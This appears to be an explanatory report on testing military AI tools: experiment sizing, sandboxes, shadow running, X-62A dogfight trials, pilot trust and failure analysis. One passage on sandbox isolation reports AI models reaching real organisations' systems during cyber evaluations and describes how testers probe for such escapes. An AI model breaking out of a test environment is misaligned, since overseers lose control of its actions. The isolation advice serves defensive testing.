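| 20 | 1,282 | 65 |
| 40 | 2,350 | 59 |

At this correlation, the comparison would need at least about 54 crews, however many plans each crew produced. Army test slides published by DOT&E define the experimental unit as the smallest unit that testers assign to a condition, such as one operator or a whole task force. In DASH that unit is normally the crew, so an analysis that treats every plan as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

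The same applies to the 6,000 solutions that a single tool produced in DASH 2, because they were all for the same 20 or so problems. If solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the 6,000 carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. Testers can also learn very little from them about how the tool would do on other problems.

An experiment with 150 crews is unrealistic for a two-week sprint. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek*, published by the Turkish business outlet Ekonomim, reported that MASH had about 100 personnel. Even if all of them had been operators, they would have formed only 33 crews of three.

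Testers need considerably fewer crews if every crew works both with and without the tool, because each crew then serves as its own comparison. Under the same assumptions, 22 crews would be enough if each wrote ten plans in each condition. This calculation assumes that the tool helps all crews about equally and that crews do not carry lessons from one condition to the other. If some crews gain a lot and others nothing, testers will need more crews.

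Testers need far fewer crews to detect very large differences. They could detect a gap like the one between 48% and 97% with about ten plans per arm, or roughly three crews after allowing for correlation, although the formula is crude at such small numbers. The best tool's lead over the crews in DASH 3 could therefore be real even if the experiment was small. Showing that a crew improves on that tool would take many more plans. Detecting a rise from 97% to 99% would require about 765 plans per arm, even if every plan were independent.

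Small experiments are also poor evidence that a tool performs as well as a crew. If the crew's plans are viable 70% of the time and the tool's 60%, testers need more than 350 independent plans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 plans from each, they would miss it more often than not, and might report that the tool was as accurate as the crew. Before making that claim, they should decide how much worse the tool could be and still be acceptable, say five percentage points, and then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger gap.

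## Sandboxes and running beside real operations

A battle lab experiment lasts a week or two, and everyone taking part knows it is an experiment. Before a tool is fielded, testers also need to see how staff use it in ordinary work over many weeks, without its mistakes affecting a real mission. They can put the tool in a sandbox, cut off from real operations, or use shadow running, in which the AI processes live inputs alongside the real operation but nobody acts on its answers.

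### What a sandbox contains

| Part | For the drone-video classifier | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Workstations with no route to the real reporting system | A practice report of a tank reaches a unit that believes it |
| Representative data | Weeks of recorded footage, including dull and blurred stretches | The classifier scores well because someone picked clear clips |
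| Copies of operators' tools | The map, chat and reporting form that analysts use on duty | A problem caused by the real display never appears |
| Access rules | Analysts cannot see the right answers, and the vendor cannot change the model mid-test | Nobody knows which version produced the results |
| Logging | Every mark, click and message, with the time | Testers know that an analyst missed a truck but not why |
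| A way to reset | Saved copies of the software and data | The second crew finds the first crew's notes on the map |

Analysts who have watched the footage will still remember where the convoy was after the sandbox is reset, so each trial needs new footage or new analysts.

Many sandboxes are for developers. The US Army opened one, Project Gatekeeper, on 23 October 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. Companies submit their code to isolated enclaves, which check it against Army standards without exposing operational data. This is meant to speed up the authority to operate, an official's decision to accept a system's security risks and let it run. It often takes months. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes.

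Software checks are useful, but they only cover the code. A classifier could pass every security check and still require analysts to click six times to reject one of its marks.

In an operational sandbox, serving staff do their normal work on realistic tasks. An analyst might work a full shift on last month's footage, answering radio calls and writing reports as usual. Because the events are over, testers can compare the reports with what later proved true. The replica targeting system in Israel's *Black Box Warfare* experiments is the kind of tool an operational sandbox needs, but testers also want the interruptions and boredom of a real shift, which a replica alone doesn't provide.

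Even in a very good operational sandbox, some analysts will be careless because no one will act on their reports, and others will be unusually careful because testers are watching. Testers can check for this by comparing the analysts' pace in the sandbox with their pace on duty. If analysts spend 30 seconds on a mark on duty but 50 in the sandbox, they will probably catch more errors in the sandbox than they would in real work.

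### Checking that the isolation works

In 2026, misconfigured cyber evaluations let AI models reach real organisations' systems during testing, so testers also have to check that the test environment is isolated. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures.

Testers can check whether the sandbox is sealed by setting up a harmless decoy server outside it, leaving the server's address in the test data and seeing whether anything contacts it. They can also try to get out themselves by sending an email, opening an outside website or using any real password they find in the copied files. They should do this before the AI is running, and again after each change to the network or the model. A new model may find a route that the old one never tried, so an earlier clean result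 is weak evidence of safety.

Information can also leak into the sandbox. If last month's footage comes with the finished reports on it, an AI that can search the files may find the right answers there. A high score would then not show that the AI can analyse the footage itself.

People can also carry information out of the sandbox. An officer who sees a tank on a sandbox screen and mentions it to a colleague on duty could start a real search for it. Labelling every screen "exercise" reduces this risk but adds another difference between the sandbox and the real display.

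### Running the AI in the shadows

Shadow running avoids the problem of artificial tasks because the staff are doing their real jobs. Live video goes to the analysts as usual, and a copy goes to the classifier through a one-way link. The classifier's answers go into storage or to evaluators. Testers later compare the classifier's answer for each vehicle with the analysts' answer and with what the vehicle turned out to be.

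The third record is the hardest to get. If analysts report a vehicle as military, someone may send a second drone to look. If they dismiss it as civilian, probably nobody checks, so when the AI has correctly identified a military vehicle that analysts dismissed, its success may go unrecognised. Testers need to check some of the dismissed vehicles too, which takes drones and analysts away from other work.

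Testers can save effort by checking every case where the AI and the analysts disagree, but only a random sample of the cases where they agree. Suppose the AI and the analysts each label the same 2,000 vehicles in a month as "military" or "civilian", and they agree on 1,880. Testers check 100 of these and find three wrong labels, which suggests about 56 shared errors in all.

| | Vehicles | AI right | Analysts right |
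|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 1,880 | about 1,824 | about 1,824 |
| Different answers | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 2,000 | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The number of shared errors is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 20 to 160), but it affects both totals equally, so it does not change which of the two did better. The analysts' lead could still be luck. If the two were equally good at the cases they disagreed on, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would happen about 8% of the time.

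These figures do not show how well the analysts would do with the AI's help. Their accuracy would be 97.2% if they always chose the right answer when they and the AI differed, and 91.2% if they always chose the wrong one. If they always deferred to the AI, it would be 93.7%, which is lower than it is now. Because analysts never see the AI's advice during shadow running, it cannot show whether they would over-rely on that advice or whether extra marks would overload them.

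Planning assistants are harder to evaluate this way. If the staff send aircraft by one route and the AI recommended another, nobody finds out what would have happened on the AI's route. Experts can score both plans blind, but their score for the AI's plan is an opinion about an operation that never took place. The staff's choices also affect what information the AI receives next, because new reports come from wherever the aircraft went.

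Evaluators who watch the answers live need a rule for when to speak up in an emergency and how to record that they did. If the classifier marks a missile launcher that the analysts have missed, staying silent to protect the experiment could get people killed. After speaking up, the evaluators should still count the launcher as one the analysts missed.

### Letting staff see the advice in stages

A staged release can close the gap left by shadow running:

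| Stage | Who sees the AI's answers | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Evaluators only | Accuracy on live inputs, and how often the AI and staff disagree |
| Delayed | Staff, after recording their own answers | Which disagreements staff find persuasive |
| Limited | Staff on randomly chosen shifts, for tasks where an error does little harm | Overreliance, underreliance and workload |
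| Wider | Staff on most shifts, including more serious tasks | Whether the results last once the extra attention stops |

In the delayed stage, staff should be free to correct a report after seeing the AI's answer, because a real report shouldn't contain a known mistake. The log keeps their first answer for comparison.

The shadow stage provides a baseline for later stages. In the example above, the AI was wrong about 126 vehicles, and the analysts, who could not see its answers, were right about 70 of those, or 56%. Suppose that in another 2,000 similar vehicles, the AI again makes 126 errors, but the analysts can now see its answers and are right about only 44 of those vehicles. Seeing the AI's answers has apparently led them to get 26 more vehicles wrong. But if they were wrong in the shadow stage about 50 of the vehicles that the AI got right, and are now wrong about only 15, they have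 also gained 35 right answers. The net gain is nine right answers in 2,000, and its value depends on which vehicles the analysts now get right and which they now get wrong.

The baseline is more reliable when more of the agreed cases are checked. With 100 checks, the true figure behind the 56% estimate could be anywhere from about 31% to 79%. With 1,000 checks and the same share of errors, the range would narrow to about 47% to 64%. Conditions may also change between stages, for example if it starts to snow. Shifts in the limited stage are therefore chosen at random, so that analysts with and without the advice face the same weather.

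Planting errors during live work is risky, because a fake tank that nobody catches could end up on a target list. It is safer to plant them in the sandbox and use the live stages to count the AI's own mistakes. Before each live stage, the program should decide what would make it go back, such as two false reports of military vehicles in a week, and keep the old way of working ready.

Expert help can make a live trial go better than later use will. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CDAO announced a 180-day pilot that places technical experts inside operational units to bring generative AI into live missions. This is a sensible way to find problems quickly, but an analyst with an expert at the next desk can ask whether a mark looks odd, and most analysts will not have that expert later. Such a trial should therefore include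 some weeks without the experts.

US policy leaves little time for testing in stages. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires adoption of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of release. Four stages of two weeks each would take 56 days. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation may leave operators with tools they do not trust.

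A program that has stored past inputs and the staff's decisions can shorten the shadow stage, because it can run the new model on a month of past work in much less than a month. The stages in which people see the model's advice are hard to shorten, because people need time to get used to a new model's mistakes.

### Classified data or substitutes

The most realistic data for a sandbox are usually classified, and new software is slow to reach them. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for unclassified use, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product only after months of security testing. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI* describes a survey that collected Defense Department technology leaders' opinions about obstacles but did not measure delays. In it, 37% named the difficulty of validating models in classified environments as a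 technical obstacle, and 45% named the limits of cross-domain systems, which move data between networks with different levels of security.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix. If the classifier fails on launchers under camouflage nets at dusk, the log showing this may be secret, and the engineer who could fix the fault may not have a clearance. The testers can describe the fault in general terms, but a description like "sometimes fails in poor light" is too vague to help much.

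Programs can start sooner and involve more companies if they use unclassified substitutes for real data, as DASH did. But the substitutes may lack what makes the work hard, such as an enemy's real methods of hiding or the gaps in real intelligence reports. How much this matters depends on what the testers want to know. Invented data may be good enough to show that analysts misread a symbol or fail to notice a frozen screen, but they are a poor basis for estimating the classifier's accuracy on real launchers.

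A reasonable compromise is to do most of the work on unclassified data and then repeat a small part of it on classified data. The Pentagon similarly plans to evaluate AI models on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before training them on classified data, according to The Decoder. Its article, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, cites an official who spoke to MIT Technology Review.

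The repeated part should include people. If analysts catch 60% of the AI's errors on the substitute data but 35% on the classified data, the first figure was misleading, even if the classifier's own accuracy hardly changed. The Pentagon has shown interest in such measurements. According to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, it asked companies for a testing system and for benchmarks covering unclassified, secret and top secret work, for a project named Mystic Depot. It also wanted the system to assess whether people and AI together do better than either alone. This was a request for proposals, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon has such a system.

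### The task force that Congress ordered

Section 1534 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026. The law's text, copied in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), names the head of CDAO as chair. The task force must list what sandboxes across the department need, match those needs to existing products, write guidance for users and, where possible, simplify security approvals. It had to brief Congress on its goals by 1 August 2026, and it closes on 1 January 2030.

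Common requirements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also highlights, could save a lot of repeated work, because units that reused an approved design would have much less to get approved. Congress also wanted the sandboxes to suit people with little technical skill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, praise this attention to training because staff need somewhere to try AI and fail. But none of the task force's listed functions is to measure how well people and AI work together, so a sandbox could meet the common requirements without logging the data a tester needs.

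As of October 2026, the task force does not appear to have published anything. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the law requires a briefing to Congress and material for users inside the department, not a public report. CDAO seems short of people for related work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports a government watchdog's finding that in February 2026 CDAO had filled only three of its ten posts for the responsible use of AI. Those posts may not be the ones that would support the task force.

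Basumallik and colleagues note that the law does not directly address how a tool should move from a sandbox into real use. They want the task force to plan how to judge when an experiment is ready, and to move successful tools out efficiently. The pressure at the Pentagon is mostly to move fast. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes the Pentagon's AI strategy as more tolerant of risk than the act's safety provisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called barriers to testing, data sharing and software approval "operational risks", according to the Pentagon. He set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law. The team cannot waive section 1534, but that section does not require a program to use a sandbox before fielding a tool.

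## Field trials with live equipment

Most faults in an AI that drives a vehicle show up only when the vehicle moves, so sandboxes and shadow running can test only part of the AI. In a field trial, crews use live equipment on land, at sea or in the air. The table shows what a trial might reveal about an imaginary robotic scout that drives ahead of an army platoon and marks possible enemy vehicles for two soldiers following in a truck.

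| Field condition | A failure that earlier tests might miss |
|---|---|
| Vibration | Rough ground shakes the camera, and the classifier loses small vehicles that it could find when parked |
| Fatigue | After a night without sleep, the soldiers accept every mark |
| Weather | Mud covers the lens, and the soldiers take the lack of marks to mean that the road is clear |
| Poor radio links | The scout stops behind a hill, and the soldiers cannot tell whether it is broken or waiting |
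| Maintenance | A mechanic refits the camera two degrees off, so every reported position is wrong |
| Improvised use | Soldiers load the scout with spare water, and it brakes too late |
| Real consequences | The truck driver is afraid of hitting the scout and stays so far back that the link fails |

Other faults come from simulation details that nobody thought important. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned to intercept other aircraft by trial and error in simulation. Its first real flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether it was steering wrongly or failing to detect the target. They then gave it a virtual target, so that it did not have to rely on its vision, and it could intercept. One difference from training was that the controller had received data 10 to 20 times a second in the earlier flights,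 rather than 40 to 50.

In simulation, each engagement ended when the drone reached its target. In real flight the drone kept going, and in three of six runs against a stationary target it turned sharply to find the target again. In two others, the safety pilot switched the controller off just before the drone reached the target, although the drone then passed through it without any input from him. If the other four runs were all hits, the score is six out of six if takeovers count as hits, four out of six if they count as misses, and four out of four if they are excluded. Testers therefore need to decide how to count takeovers before the trial.

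### The order of a trial

Testers first set entry criteria, the results that the system and its crew must reach in simulation before the field trial. For the scout, these might be no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs and a crew that takes control within three seconds in 19 of 20 attempts. Meeting the criteria shows only that the trial is worth starting. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, told testers to expect a mismatch between simulation and reality. He was then a US Air Force colonel in charge of operational testing of the F-35 fighter.

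Next, the testers write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the trial is safe enough to run. This is difficult when nobody can predict what the AI will do. Javorsek asks whether physical limits can bound its behaviour. If so, testers calculate the risk from those limits, and if not, they redesign the test or the system. For example, nobody may know which way the scout will turn, but a speed governor and a fence limit where it can go before someone stops it. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), taking people out of direct control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

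The safety case leads to limits on what the AI may do. For example, the scout might be allowed to choose its own path but not to exceed 15 km/h or come within 50 metres of people on foot. One of the guidebook's methods is runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors the AI and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. A person can also take over. Testers should record every override and takeover, because a run that ended safely only because the software or a person intervened is not a success for the AI. Replaying the takeovers in a simulator may show which ones were unnecessary.

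The instruments have to record what the AI received and did, what the soldiers saw and said, and where the scout really was, all on the same clock. If the screen recording has timestamps that are four seconds late, a crew that reacted to a fault in two seconds will seem to have reacted before the fault happened.

Testers then raise the difficulty one step at a time, so they know which change caused a failure. They might start on an empty track by day, then add other traffic, then darkness, then radio jamming.

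The last stage is free play, in which soldiers acting as the enemy, called an opposing force, try to beat the platoon by any means the safety rules allow. They might block the road with a cart or lure the scout into a ditch. Because no two runs will be alike, free play is good for finding failures but gives poor estimates of how often they happen.

The debrief should take place the same day, with the recording running. It helps to ask the soldiers separately what they thought the scout was doing at each surprise, before they agree on a shared account. The opposing force should attend too, because it knows which of its tricks the platoon never noticed.

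### The X-62A and Air Combat Evolution

The US Air Force and DARPA followed roughly this order when they put AI in control of a fighter. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in combat. It chose the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem.

The first stage, the AlphaDogfight Trials, took place entirely in simulation and explored whether AI agents, programs that fly the aircraft, could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight contractor teams competed in August 2020, and the winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. However, nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). An agent that ignores the risk of a collision can try shots that a pilot would refuse,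 so the 5–0 score probably overstated its advantage.

The teams next worked through two more kinds of simulation, which *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop. In both, the flight software controls a simulated aircraft, but in hardware-in-the-loop simulation it runs on real equipment. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agency had planned to fly smaller aircraft next but saved a year or more by going straight to a full-sized jet.

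Skipping a step was reasonable because the jet had unusually good protection. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Current reports that the jet's system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. The jet also carried two pilots. The one in front ran the tests, while the one behind watched the wider situation and kept the aircraft safe, programme manager Ryan Hefron told Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*.

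The AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated, so the aircraft could not collide with them. Four developers supplied agents for ACE. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and some updated agents flew within 14 hours. Hefron reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

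One such difference concerned the gun. Pilots found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a shot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how engineers added this limit to the agent's training, and claims that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI is one of the developers, so the claim needs independent support, but the fault is believable because a near miss cannot frighten a simulated opponent.

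By September 2023, ACE had made 21 test flights in three periods, and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A then fought a crewed F-16. The trials began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

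If their combined closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the jets were 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot who noticed a wrong turn at that distance would have had almost no time to correct it. The real protection must have come from the earlier build-up, the limits on distance and the automatic trips. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* also reports no violations of the training rules, which set out safe and ethical conduct for pilots.

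Officials would not disclose who won, citing national security. Hefron told Breaking Defense (*In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024) that the question did not capture the nuance of the testing. He has a point, since the main aim was to find out whether a learning-based agent could fly a fighter safely near another aircraft. But without the result, outsiders cannot say how well the AI fights.

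### Measuring whether pilots trust the AI

ACE researchers also needed to know whether a pilot could leave the flying to an AI and concentrate on directing the wider battle. The University of Iowa fitted L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses, and Air Force test pilots flew in the jets.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment in which nine pilots did a mission-management task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The experiment included nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers recorded when pilots switched the agent off, how much they checked on it, their mental workload and how well they did the management task. They compared these measures with ordinary trust questionnaires.

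The measures are useful because the pilot doesn't have to stop to answer questions, but they are hard to interpret. A pilot who seldom checks the agent may trust it for good reason, trust it too much or be too busy to look. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet separated appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. Testers could separate them by making the agent fly badly on some runs, at a safe height and without telling the pilot which. If pilots switched the agent off in eight of ten bad runs and one of ten good ones, the rate of overreliance would be 20% and the rate of underreliance 10%.

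*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the AI's control of it was simulated. With the attention aid, pilots did better at their other tasks, their workload fell and their trust in the autonomy rose. The first two results are clear improvements, but higher trust is good only if the AI is reliable enough to warrant it, which a trial with simulated AI control cannot show.

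Pilots may refuse to use the AI at all. The War Zone's article on DASH 2 mentions DARPA tests several years earlier that put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article spends only one sentence on this and doesn't give the date, the aircraft or what the assistant was about to do, so it is unclear whether he rejected a good tool or prevented an accident.

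Testers should still include such pilots in the results. Suppose a tool raises the share of successful missions from 60% to 80% among pilots who use it, but a quarter of pilots switch it off and stay at 60%. The squadron's average is then 75%, but leaving out the pilots who refused would raise it to 80%. It would also hide the most important finding, that a quarter of the pilots refused to use the tool.

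Stanford University (2026) reports a more recent trial in which 24 pilots from the Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without an AI assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to test whether the assistant helped by measuring workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing faults. Comparing flights with and without a tool is a much better way to judge it than flying only with it, provided that half the pilots start with the assistant and the two scenarios are equally hard.

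But even 24 pilots may be too few. Suppose eight of them diagnosed a fault only with the assistant, two only without it, and the other 14 did equally well either way. If the assistant made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Test pilots are also trained to investigate strange behaviour in aircraft, so pilots in an ordinary squadron might do worse.

### From a pilot on board to an uncrewed wingman

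All these flights had a pilot on board, but the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft will fly as uncrewed wingmen. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also points out that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors, contested conditions such as jamming, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. The F-16 pilot in 2023 was a real opponent but presumably kept to the training rules.

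Later flights have begun to fill some of these gaps:

- **Safety limits.** In September 2024, the X-62A flew with software that stops the aircraft from breaking set limits. Pilots deliberately tried to break them, and the software passed all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). A human was flying, so the flights tested the limiter and not an AI pilot.
- **Missile evasion.** In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then flew them on the X-62A, Aerospace America reports.
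- **Live sensors.** In a project called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, according to the Air Force Test Center.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The test matters mainly because the Air Force is converting several F-16s, while there is only one X-62A. DARPA plans to fly several agents together and eventually have pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. James Valpiani, who was managing the work, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether it could be trusted.

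Results from AI-controlled F-16s may not apply to a wingman. The pilot in the F-16 feels every turn and can reach a switch to disengage the AI, while a pilot directing a wingman several kilometres away sees a symbol on a screen and depends on a radio link. To test how well the pilot copes with losing that link, evaluators could cut it for 40 seconds during an attack, then ask the pilot where the wingman is and what it will do next. They would learn little about this from flights on which the AI behaves perfectly.

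Without a safety pilot, the wingman also needs another safeguard, such as automatic trips, a controller on the ground or an escort aircraft. Testers have to try these too, preferably over an empty range. An emergency command that depends on the radio offers little protection if the link is lost.

### How little a few flights can prove

Live flights are expensive, so trials have few runs. If a system has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as

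1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. For 14 runs that is 19%, and for 21 it is 13%. The 14 successful test points of the safety limiter are therefore encouraging but compatible with a fairly high failure rate. They also covered different combinations of limits, so the limiter may have had very few attempts at any one of them.

The 21 ACE flights are even harder to treat as repeated tests of one system, because the engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. The agent that fought the F-16 therefore differed from the one that had flown nine months earlier. The clean record is better evidence for the team's testing method, including its build-up and safety trips, than for the reliability of any one version.

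For large numbers of runs, the formula is close to 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that an AI has fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 flight hours would therefore take about 3,000 hours with no such failure. Javorsek similarly cited self-driving cars, which he said would need to drive 275 million miles to prove themselves at least as trustworthy as human drivers. The Air Force had one or two suitable aircraft, and he wanted whole squadrons converted and thousands of hours flown. The measure would be hours flown per disengagement, meaning each time the pilot takes over.

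More hours would help, but this measure is easy to improve for the wrong reasons. It rises if testers choose easy missions, or if pilots stop paying attention or feel pressure not to touch the switch. Testers should report it separately for each kind of mission, along with the near misses that the pilot failed to notice.

The weather changes between runs, and the opposing force learns from each one. Testers should therefore alternate runs with and without the AI within the same day, and vary which comes first.

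### Telling a test from a demonstration

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it against a crewed F-16. During the hour-long flight, the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other and Kendall felt five times the force of gravity, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Afterwards he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

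The ACE team had been running tests for the flight since April, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that worked on the programme. The Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*, called the flight a public statement of confidence. It was a brave demonstration, but it was practically no evidence for Kendall's conclusion, because flying well does not show that an AI can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner or recognise when an attack would be illegal.

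A few questions help to separate the two:

| Question | In a test | In a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as failure? | The testers wrote it down beforehand | Nobody said, or only a crash would count |
| What can the opponent do? | Try to win | Follow the script |
| Which runs do the organisers report? | All of them, including those they stopped early | The one that the visitors saw |
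| Who operates the system? | Typical users, if the question is how units will perform | The developers or a hand-picked crew |
| What happens after a failure? | It goes in the results | The team fixes it before the visitors arrive |

Demonstrations have some value because one success proves that the system can work at least once, and a failure is very informative. But the press would see a failure, so organisers have a strong incentive to demonstrate something they already know will work.

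The same event can be a test of one thing and a demonstration of another. The 2023 dogfights were a proper test of safety because they had safety rules that the AI could have broken, a real opponent and a record of whether the safety pilot stepped in, although the only published results come from the sponsors. On combat skill, no scores are public, only a statement that the agents "performed well in general", which is about as much as a demonstration would have provided.

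The same questions apply to companies' figures. Shield AI's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone in 2024 that the company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9% of engagements. He did not say how many engagements it fought, who the opponents were or whether any of the engagements took place outside a simulator.

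## Turning findings into design changes

When a test produces a failure, the testers have to find out why it happened before anyone can fix it. In DASH 2, software proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for cloud. Neither The War Zone nor Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a crew accepting such a plan, but suppose it happened in a simulated mission. A planning aid recommends a heat-seeking missile against a launcher under thick cloud, a hurried operator accepts the plan, and the missile fails to find the launcher.

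### Reconstructing the event

The testers begin with the log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:15 | The aid receives a report of thick cloud over the target area |
| 10:05:00 | The target arrives |
| 10:05:08 | The aid offers four plans and ranks the heat-seeking missile first |
| 10:05:40 | The operator opens the first plan |
| 10:05:52 | The operator accepts it without opening the weather page |
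| 10:11:30 | The missile fails to find the launcher |

Testers can tell from the log that the weather report was available, but not why the operator skipped the weather page. She may have assumed that the aid had checked the weather, or not known that cloud blocks the missile's sensor, or known that the aid had not checked and that cloud mattered but had no time to look. Each cause would need a different fix. When testers replay the recording with her, "What did you know about the weather here?" is a better question than "Why did you ignore the weather?", which invites an excuse.

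The testers also need to know what the aid did with the cloud report. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems compares recording a model's inputs, outputs and internal behaviour to fitting an aircraft with a flight data recorder. Programs have to arrange this recording early, because the contract determines what data the government can see. In some systems the government cannot query the model separately from the rest of the software. If the vendor stores only the final recommendation, testers may never learn whether the aid misread the cloud report or did not use it.

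### Finding the cause

| Where the fault might be | How to check |
|---|---|
| Data | Compare the cloud report in the log with the simulator's actual weather |
| Model | Run the same problem under clear sky and under cloud, and compare the plans |
| Display | Give other operators the same plan with the cloud shown beside the weapon |
| Division of tasks | Find out who had the job of checking the weather, and whether that person had time |
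| Training | Ask operators, with no time limit, which weapons work in cloud |
| Procedure | See whether the crew's checklist includes the weather, and at what point |

The check on the model is a form of metamorphic testing, which the guidebook recommends when nobody knows the right answer but testers know how it should change when the inputs change. Suppose the testers rerun 100 stored problems, and the aid picks a heat-seeking weapon for 30 of them under clear sky and for 29 under thick cloud. The weather then has almost no effect on the aid's choices. The testers can also change something irrelevant, such as the target's code name, which should not change the plans.

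Testers should also examine the test problems with cloudy weather that went well. The aid may have chosen a radar-guided missile because it was closer rather than because of the clouds. The Department of Defense warns that a good outcome is limited evidence about an AI unless testers also establish that it reached the decision for valid reasons.

The testers can separate the human causes by giving the same bad plan to three groups of 20 operators under different conditions. If 12 accept it in the original conditions, 11 after a refresher on the missile, and only 3 with a full minute to decide, then lack of time is clearly a large part of the problem. The groups are too small to show whether the refresher helped a little.

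Most failures have several causes. The guidebook describes an analysis of two accidents involving Cruise's self-driving cars. In one, a car dragged a pedestrian, and in the other, a car hit an articulated bus. The analysis found faults at four levels: the state had set no standards for design and operation, the neural networks could not predict the consequences of events around the car, the lane maps were out of date, and testing had not covered every safety-critical condition. Updating the maps alone would have left the other three faults in place.

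In the cloud case, the aid did not account for the weather, the display showed it on a separate page, and the operator was in a hurry. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the failure. But the display may also put other important information, such as an airfield closure, on a separate page, and the aid may also fail to account for smoke. The engineers should look for these related faults before they choose a fix.

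### Four possible repairs

Suppose the aid writes 1,000 plans during an exercise, 300 of them with heat-seeking weapons. Cloud would defeat the weapon in 50 plans, and operators now accept 30 of those. The table gives plausible but invented results for each repair:

| Repair | Bad plans accepted | Added work | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather rule in the software | 2 | Almost none for the operator | Blocks good plans under thin cloud, and fails if the weather report is missing |
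| Warning on the display | 18 | 150 warnings at 5 seconds each, or 12.5 minutes | Operators stop reading, because 100 of the 150 warnings are false |
| Mandatory weather check for heat-seeking weapons | 10 | 300 checks at 15 seconds each, or 75 minutes | Operators tick the box from habit, and other tasks wait |
| More training | 25 | Two hours per person, with refreshers | Knowledge fades, and new arrivals may miss the course |

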